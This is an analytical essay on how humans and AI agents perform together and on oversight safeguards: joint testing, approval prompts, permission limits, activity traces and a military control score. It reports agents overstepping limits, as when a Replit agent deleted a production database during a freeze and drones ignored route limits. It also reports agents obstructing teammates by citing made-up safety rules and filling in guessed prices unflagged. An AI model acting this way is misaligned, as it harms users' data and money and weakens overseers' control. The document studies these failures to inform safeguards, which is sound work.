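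Separate scores can also lead to choosing the wrong agent. Suppose the supplier offers a new version that is right on 88% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones. Its average is 84%, up from 80%, so it beats the old version on any benchmark with this mix of cases. But the good pair's accuracy drops from 92.5% to 87.5%, because the operator relies on the agent only for hard cases, where the new version is worse.

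### Nurses and misleading predictions

A method called *Joint Activity Testing* measures how a person and an agent perform together. Testers have people work through cases on which the agent does well, poorly or somewhere in between, and report the results for each kind of case instead of one average. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the method's developers, describes a study they published in npj Digital Medicine.

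In that study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers counted high ratings for emergency patients and low ratings for the others as good performance. The participants worked under four conditions:

- without AI
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
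- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker.

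A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well participants told the two groups of patients apart. Suppose that, without AI, they rate emergency patients 3 points higher on average than the others. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss closes it. A 120% loss reverses it, so that participants worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

The separate results had looked promising. Unaided nurses easily handled cases that the algorithm struggled with, so in principle they could have corrected its mistakes. But they followed misleading predictions on cases they would otherwise have judged correctly. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

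The percentages describe the extremes, so the net effect depends on how often each occurs. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the effects cancel out if about 36% of predictions are misleading and the rest are correct. A tool with a smaller share of misleading predictions would help on average. But the average is a poor guide here, because slightly better judgements about several stable patients don't make up for missing one who is about to collapse.

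The study is also a limited guide to real wards. Students made up 97% of the participants, and participants rated old records, whereas a nurse on duty can look at the patient. The developers say that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show that. The developers also have an interest in the method's success because they are building software for it.

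### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

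The shortfall was small, with a *Hedges' g* of −0.23. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pairs would average 2.3 points below the better solo performer.

One team in that collection used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
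|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI had the same score on both tasks, so a test of the AI alone would not have revealed the 21-point difference between the pairs. But the people's solo scores would have helped predict it. Across all the experiments, pairs did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, the two solo scores together can at least predict whether a pair will beat its better member.

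Newer evidence makes that rule less certain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). But this time pairs outperformed people by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. When the person is stronger, the person alone is the standard in both comparisons, so the clear advantage that such pairs had in 2024 does not seem to have carried over.

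Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the opening example, where the good pair leaves each kind of case to whichever member is better at it. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection fixed such a division in advance, too few for a firm result. The newer finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

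Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results include a test of the AI alone, so most of these studies can't show whether the person improved on the machine. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses slightly underestimate pairs because they compare them with the better of two measured scores, which is more likely to have benefited from luck. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular mission.

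### A hospital trial with fewer deaths

Good evidence for a joint system comes from four hospitals in the northeastern United States. Nurses often notice subtle changes in a patient, such as paler skin or slight confusion, before the vital signs get worse. They then check the patient more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to detect these patterns in the records. It updates a green, yellow or red risk score every hour, which the patient's nurses and doctors see in their patient list.

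Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue as usual for a year. Patients' risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the system (about 5.5 per 1,000) and 265 of 27,869 stays without it (about 9.5 per 1,000). The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower with CONCERN, but unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%.

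The extra transfers could make the system look better than it was, because the analysis counts a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. It leaves out patients who were unexpectedly moved to intensive care and died there. But even if all the extra transferred patients had died, these uncounted deaths would explain less than half of the difference in deaths. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 58 fewer transfers and 133 more deaths.

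The developers had already tested the model on past records, where it was right more than 97% of the time. Accuracy means little when few patients deteriorate, but the model also scored high on a more useful measure, how well it ranked patients by risk (an area under the curve of 95%). The component test correctly suggested that the tool was promising. But the tool could reduce deaths only if staff noticed the score, believed it and acted sooner, and a test on past records could not show whether they would.

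The trial and the nurses' experiment are compatible, because a tool can mislead staff about a few patients and still save lives overall, and those few won't be visible in a trial that reports totals. The tools also have different purposes. Nurses in the experiment had to weigh the prediction against their own judgement, whereas CONCERN shows nurses' concerns to doctors who might otherwise miss them. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

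This dependence means that the model's score can change with nurses' behavior. If nurses began to rely on a green icon and checked those patients less, the model would receive fewer signs of concern and might show green more often. None of the trial's outcomes measured whether this happened.

The trial also had no group in which the model made decisions alone, so it supports the finding that AI can improve on people's unaided work but can't show whether the combination was better than the model alone. A weaker study of a different warning system also found an improvement. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, though other changes over the same period may have contributed.

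### More code but few extra releases

Software development allows a different test, because researchers can follow the work from the first lines of code to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

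| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = without the tools) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who used commits alone to predict the growth in releases would have been right that releases would rise, but would have overestimated the increase sixfold.

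Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and prepare the release, and most have not become much faster at this. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to zero.

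A simplified version of their model shows what this means. If AI-written code and human effort are equally important and human effort stays the same, output is

(½ × *A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *A* is the amount of code relative to the original level. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Making the agent even faster at writing code would then achieve almost nothing, while helping people review it could achieve a lot.

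Even a release falls short of the final goal if nobody uses the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. A growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether these apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

These results measure how much developers produce, so they don't show that missions fail more often. A 30% increase in releases is a real gain, and each release may contain more than before. The study was also not randomised, so developers who adopted the tools may have been planning more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

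### Three agents with conflicting jobs

When several agents work together, each can do its own job well and still harm the mission. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, a 2026 conference abstract by Volkova, describes a simulated drone on a reconnaissance flight. The Pilot agent flies the drone, the Navigator agent enforces limits on the route, and the Photographer agent has to get the required pictures. Their goals can conflict, for example when the best place for a photograph lies outside the safe route.

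The simulation changes one factor at a time while keeping the others constant. The factors concern the agents (such as their autonomy), the simulated operator (such as expertise and vigilance) or the conditions (such as fuel and communications). Software then searches each flight's log for ten categories of risk, rates the severity of what it finds and calculates a score.

Some agents chose efficient but unsafe routes and disregarded the Navigator's limits. Others followed the agreed route but positioned themselves so that a teammate could not do its job, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist. Nobody had programmed either behaviour. A test of the Pilot alone might give an unsafe route a high score for efficiency, and it would miss the obstruction because there would be no teammate to obstruct.

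The numerical results are much weaker. Volkova reports that fuel level lowered the risk of missing an anomaly by 160.7% and raised the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. A risk can't fall by more than 100%, and the abstract doesn't explain the figure. Perhaps the normalised score can go below zero, or perhaps Volkova divided the change by the lower of the two scores, in which case the real reduction would be about 62%. It is also unclear from the abstract whether more or less fuel produced these effects.

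Only three of the 22 combinations of factor and risk were statistically significant: the two for fuel, and one in which communication status reduced inadequate supervision by 8%. Volkova writes that autonomy, safety alignment and operator expertise also each lowered one risk and raised another, and concludes that no single factor is always protective. The abstract gives no significant result for any of these three factors, though the conclusion may still be true. The experiments used one language model, Gemma-4, and simulated operators.

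It still makes sense to score each risk separately. Suppose a change cuts missed anomalies from 10 to 5 per 100 flights but raises supervision failures from 2 to 6. The total falls from 12 to 11, so a single safety score that counts both equally improves. But if one supervision failure does as much harm as three missed anomalies, the weighted total rises from 16 to 23.

### The case for testing the parts

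Tests of the agent alone are practical to repeat on a large scale because the agent can work through the cases unattended. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy, testers need about 900 cases with the old version and 900 with the new one. At ten minutes a case, a joint test would take 300 hours of operators' time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists other requirements of joint tests, such as recruiting people with the right expertise and setting fixed rules for how they may work with the agent.

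Rare failures make the difference even larger. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. They can run that many with software in a simulator, but rarely with a trained crew. Component tests are also easier to repeat exactly, because testers can restore an agent to its earlier state, while a person remembers the previous run.

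Separate tests can also rule out a bad combination. In the opening example, if the person's and the agent's errors are independent, at least one of them is right in about 97% of cases. If the operator only chooses between the two answers, the pair can't score higher than that, even if the operator always recognises the right one. An organisation that needs 99% can therefore reject this pair without a joint test. But it can't approve the pair for a mission that needs 90% from separate tests alone, because an operator who chose the wrong answer whenever the two disagreed would score only about 60%.

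The 97% limit depends on how often the person and the agent are both wrong about the same case, which testers can measure by giving each of them the same cases separately. The limit doesn't apply to open-ended work such as writing a plan, where the two can produce something that neither would have produced alone.

Some researchers claim to predict much more from separate measurements. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports a formula that predicts how accurately human-AI pairs label images. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the actual results and were off by 2.1% on average. This is good evidence that component tests can work for simple, repeated judgements. But the study matched each participant with many different models, which suggests that it combined recorded answers rather than having people respond to the AI. The nurses did badly because they changed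 their judgements after seeing a prediction, and recorded answers can't show that effect.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to focus on human-AI teams, but still proposes starting with tests of the agent alone. Developers would use these for basic screening, then try designs with simulated users, and test with real people before deployment. The simulated users are the weakest part of this plan, since current ones probably show too little of people's fatigue, biases and variety. The paper acknowledges this limit and says simulations should not replace the final tests.

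How much the final tests matter depends on the mission. If an agent works alone for most of the mission and people take over only occasionally, a component test covers most of what happens, though it leaves out the handovers. Military programmes often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of readiness levels. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) criticise this scale for ignoring human trust. They argue that commanders can't have confidence in an AI that works well in isolation but confuses its operators, and they propose adding separate criteria for the readiness of people and data. They don't show that their framework predicts which systems will fail.

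Joint tests show whether a combination worked, but often not why. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial in which fewer patients died when doctors received AI alerts about heart recordings, but the researchers could not fully explain why. This makes it hard to know whether another hospital would get the same result.

A joint result also becomes outdated when the supplier updates the agent or operators change how they use it. Repeating a full trial after every update would be too expensive, but an organisation can rerun a fixed set of cases on the agent and compare its accuracy on each kind of case before and after the update. In the opening example, the update raised the agent's average accuracy from 80% to 84% but lowered its accuracy on hard cases from 90% to 80%. The average alone would suggest an improvement, but the organisation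 would need to test the pair again because of the drop on hard cases.

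## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and which move it?

A safeguard reduces risk if fewer missions fail after an organisation adds it, or if the failures do less harm. It merely moves the risk if one kind of failure becomes rarer and another becomes more common. An organisation that counts only the failures a safeguard was meant to prevent can't tell whether the safeguard reduced the risk or moved it.

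| Safeguard | What it acts on | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower autonomy | How much the agent does before a person takes part | People have more output to check, and may act on errors themselves |
| Approval checkpoints | The catch rate just before an action | Approving becomes a habit |
| Limits on access and irreversible actions | The harm one error can do | The limits block useful work, so people switch them off |
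| Better displays of the agent's activity | The effort needed to find an error | People become surer of answers they wrongly accept |
| Previews of consequences | What the operator knows before approving | The predictions are wrong, or there are too many |
| Training with the agent | The operator's understanding of the agent | The operator settles on one way of working too early |
| Planned operation without the agent | The skill and attention needed to take over | Results may be worse during practice |

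### Lower autonomy

Wang and colleagues argue from their 695 incidents that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't prevent it, since all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. They also argue that it matters whether anyone takes part before the step that does the damage.

In one of their cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could only report would have returned a list, and if the list was wrong, the journalist would have lost a few minutes instead of $31. So when a safeguard changes the form of a failure, it can also make the failure much less harmful, a point that tends to get too little weight in the argument. This can't be relied on, though, because in the Chinese ship case the chatbot could only report and its error still sent aircraft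 into the air.

The corpus can't show how often lower autonomy helps, partly because Wang and colleagues use only two levels of autonomy. They code autonomy as high both when a user approves a plan before the agent starts and when a user reads a summary afterwards. Moving from summaries to plan approval might prevent many incidents, but this coding would not reveal it.

### Approval checkpoints

A checkpoint makes the agent ask for permission before it acts. The best figures on checkpoints are discouraging. They come from coding agents, which can ask hundreds of times in a session.

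Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show how well they review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. The share of dangerous commands that people stop is a better measure. In Anthropic's tests, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to a second-hand account on the website Hyrax. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

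On these figures, the testers would add little even as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and if the testers stopped 13.6% of those, they would catch about 16. But Anthropic sells the agent and used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so an independent group should repeat it. That group should also count the harmless commands each reviewer blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

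Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read a plan carefully and then approve the individual prompts that follow with little thought, which would favour fewer, larger checkpoints. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts can omit what users need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, they approved a prompt that gave them too little information (some reports fall into both groups). The prompts showed the command instead of its effect on the files, so a request to run a setup script looked routine whatever the script did.

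An approval prompt can fail to catch an error even when the user reads it carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than trust, and suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. This would help users focus on the few approvals that matter most.

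Operators who approve actions automatically can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from the prompts to the agent's work, though the data don't show whether they caught more errors as a result.

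### Limits on access and irreversible actions

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from one wrong action, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds was doing a routine task in a test environment. Its access token was issued for managing web domains but also let it delete live data. No human reviewer could have stopped the deletion in time, but a narrower token would have prevented it. Backups that the token couldn't reach would have made the data recoverable.

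Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that nobody can add an undo button afterwards, because an action can be undone only if it left intact whatever the reversal needs. Some actions also affect people outside the organisation. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

A written prohibition is much weaker than a technical limit. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything during a freeze, and it deleted his production database anyway. The agent received the prohibition through the same channel as its tasks, so the prohibition was one more instruction to weigh against the others. A technical limit also has to apply to the agent itself. If Kiro did inherit an engineer's permissions, Amazon's controls failed to meet that requirement.

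These cases show how limits could have worked, but they are not trials, and limits have drawbacks. Claude Code's sandbox isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but laborious, because users have to configure every new capability. Some users switch off all permission prompts instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox also protects only if somebody has configured it correctly. Even a sensible permission may not fit a later situation, according to an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

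A strict limit can protect less than a looser one if more users switch it off. Suppose a strict limit prevents 90% of serious errors when it is on, but 40% of users switch it off. It then prevents 54% overall. If a looser limit prevents 70% when it is on and only 5% of users switch it off, it prevents about 67% overall.

### The Control Quality Score

Limits can also change during a mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes tightening a military agent's limits when its operators start to lose control of it. Its *Control Quality Score* is the lowest of six measures, each scaled so that 1 is best. The table gives the six measures at two points in the paper's example, in which eight drones watch a river crossing.

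| Measure | What it compares | Start | 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | What the operator meant and what the agent understood | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Correction | How far the agent's behaviour changed and how far the operator wanted it to change | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Beliefs | The agent's and the operator's confidence in key judgements, using the largest gap | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Irreversibility | The remaining budget for actions that are hard to undo and the full budget | 0.98 | 0.71 |
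| Synchronisation | The time since the last confirmed status report and the longest time allowed | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Swarm | The number of agents that respond and behave consistently and the total number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | The lowest of the six | **0.92** | **0.58** |

The irreversibility measure gives each action a score between 0 and 1 depending on how hard it is to undo. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to stop and ask for new authorisation.

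The mission continues normally while the score is above 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may act only to preserve themselves, and each action needs explicit authorisation. Below 0.2, they switch to a safe behaviour fixed in advance. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions.

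Twenty-three minutes into the example, three drones accept false sensor data about a target, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells them to disregard the target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the drone's beliefs based on the false data. The score recovers to 0.71 and, after a status check at 45 minutes, to 0.86.

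Sahoo worked this scenario out on paper, without real or simulated drones, and some numbers don't fit the formulas. The drone carried out 0.4 of the correction, but Sahoo divides this by a target of 0.6, so it enters the score as 0.67. Elsewhere in the scenario, Sahoo uses the undivided ratio. Using it here would have lowered the score to 0.40, on the border of the next level of restriction. The recovery to 0.86 is also odd, because the drone had already used 29% of the irreversibility budget. That portion isn't restored over time, so the score could not rise above 0.71 unless the commander enlarged the budget or reset the count.

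Taking the lowest value is cautious, since a high value on one measure can't offset a low value on another. But it doesn't show how many measures are low. The score would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed the correction completely. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the six measures wrongly falls below a threshold 2% of the time, independently of the others, the agents will face needless restrictions about 11% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>).

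Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that researchers still have to evaluate the load on operators. It could be heavy, because operators must state their confidence in every key judgement and specify how much each correction should change. A commander who is losing track of the mission has the least time to do this. Restricting an agent in steps still seems better than choosing between full operation and shutdown, but there is no evidence yet that using this score would restrict it at the right moments.

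### Better displays of agent activity

Agents often show a *trace*, a record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. In principle, a clearer trace makes errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

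In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves with its standard trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

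The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the types, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

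| Result | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display raised accuracy by two judgements, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came from accepting more right answers, so the new display did not help participants catch more wrong ones.

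The time saving is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, and the interval for the rise in participants' confidence only just excludes zero. The study had too few participants to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. The higher confidence is still worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to look again.

The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick. Software-generated annotations could add further errors. All the participants worked at a large technology firm, had used agents before, and could search the web freely, so a hurried operator might do worse with either display.

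A display is more likely to help if it shows evidence the agent didn't use. Changes to Maven after the Minab strike let it flag inconsistent intelligence, which could help if it checks the intelligence against newer data and somebody has time to act on the flags.

### Previews of consequences

A trace helps people judge what an agent has done, while a preview shows what may happen if they approve its next step. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents simulate several possible futures before asking for a decision.

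In one example, an agent planning a trip suggests a flight with a one-hour connection. A user who sees only that suggestion might approve it because it is cheap. A preview would show that the flight has a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight costs $50 more but avoids the risk. The user could work out that the later flight is worth the extra $50 if a delay would cost more than about $167 (50 / 0.30). The preview might also include a route through another airport that the user had not considered.

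Designers have to decide how far ahead to simulate, how many alternatives to show and how much detail to include. The results can quickly become more than people can take in. Three options at each of four steps already produce 81 possible futures. He and Lim suggest showing only the futures that involve a real trade-off or a hidden risk, but the system then has to recognise which futures those are.

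They have not tested the proposal. Their paper explains the idea and describes the travel example, but includes no user study. They warn that simulations by language models may invent details or be too optimistic. A preview made by the same model as the plan would probably share the plan's mistakes, and could make a bad plan more convincing.

Previews are most promising where software can calculate an effect instead of predicting it. A user who asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The software could have listed the files it was about to delete without predicting anything. The user would still have had to read the list, and a list of 10,000 files would hardly be more useful than the command itself.

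### Training with the agent

Operators can also learn about an agent before the mission. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this in a surveillance game with 60 players, split into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the agent, another played a training round with it, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. Each participant then played four rounds of four minutes.

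The player and the agent each flew an aircraft and tried to identify targets and their weapons. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so a good strategy was to give the agent the dangerous work. Both trained groups did this more than the control group, especially in the first two rounds.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz about the agent (out of 3) |
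|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practised with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

The training barely changed the scores, and the difference in quiz results was not statistically significant. A study with 20 people per group could easily miss a moderate benefit, but better coordination with an agent doesn't guarantee a better result.

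The document gave participants the quickest start but may have made them too cautious. They tended to leave all the dangerous work to the agent. This typically earned about 1,300 points: 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To earn the bonus for finishing early, they had to take some of the risk themselves. Participants who had practised with the agent experimented more with its automatic mode, but reported more effort and frustration. Seven people in the study micromanaged the agent so much that they neglected their own aircraft.

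Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the document with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test this combination. Their agent followed fixed rules, and the game did not measure whether people noticed when the agent went wrong. Training people to notice would require cases in which the agent fails, such as those used in Joint Activity Testing. Operators would also need new practice after any update that changed the situations in which the agent fails.

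### Planned operation without the agent

An organisation can schedule periods in which people do the work themselves, to preserve their skills and their habit of paying attention. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash that shows why this might matter. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip it was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Practice without Autopilot might have kept up his driving skills, but it wouldn't necessarily have made him watch the road while Autopilot was on.

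The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. In the three-year colonoscopy study that found no decline, only half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors kept practicing without it. Regular practice may have protected their skill, but the study had no group that always used AI, so the doctors might have kept their skill without that practice.

Practising without the agent also worsens results when the agent would have improved them. Based on the detection rates in the Norwegian colonoscopy study, inexperienced doctors who did one examination in ten without AI would find polyps of at least 5 mm in roughly 3 to 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on a simulator would avoid this loss, provided that the simulator reproduces the problems people will face when the agent fails.

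### Where each view would spend the money

Someone who blames faulty parts would spend mainly on better agents and automatic checks. The classifier's 89%, compared with the testers' 13.6%, strongly supports this if the figures hold up. But a better agent can lead people to check less. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while the operator's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors stay at 0.4% of actions.

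People who think missions fail through loss of control would prioritize enforced constraints, such as narrow permissions, separate backups and limits on irreversible actions. These don't depend on vigilance, so they are the best safeguards to add first where an agent can do permanent damage within seconds. They help less where the harm comes through what people believe. In the ship case, the useful constraint would have been on the commanders rather than on the chatbot.

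The teamwork view supports putting resources into people's ability to notice and recover from problems. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue for this in military operations in *Losing the Loop*, a US National Defense University essay. They want training in judgement as well as technical skill, mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, and autonomy levels that commanders adjust to the risk. They argue that risk rises when people become less engaged, and not simply because autonomy increases. They don't test their model, and the results on approval prompts suggest that a mandatory checkpoint alone won't keep people engaged.

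The choice of safeguard should depend partly on how much time people have to respond. Training is of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds, but the crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes, and no restriction on the autopilot would have helped after it disconnected. An organisation could sort its possible failures by whether a person would have time to stop them and whether anyone could undo them afterwards. It should first fund constraints against failures that people could neither stop in time nor undo. For failures that people would have time to stop, it has to find out whether they would do so, for example by introducing harmless errors in exercises and counting how many the operators fix.
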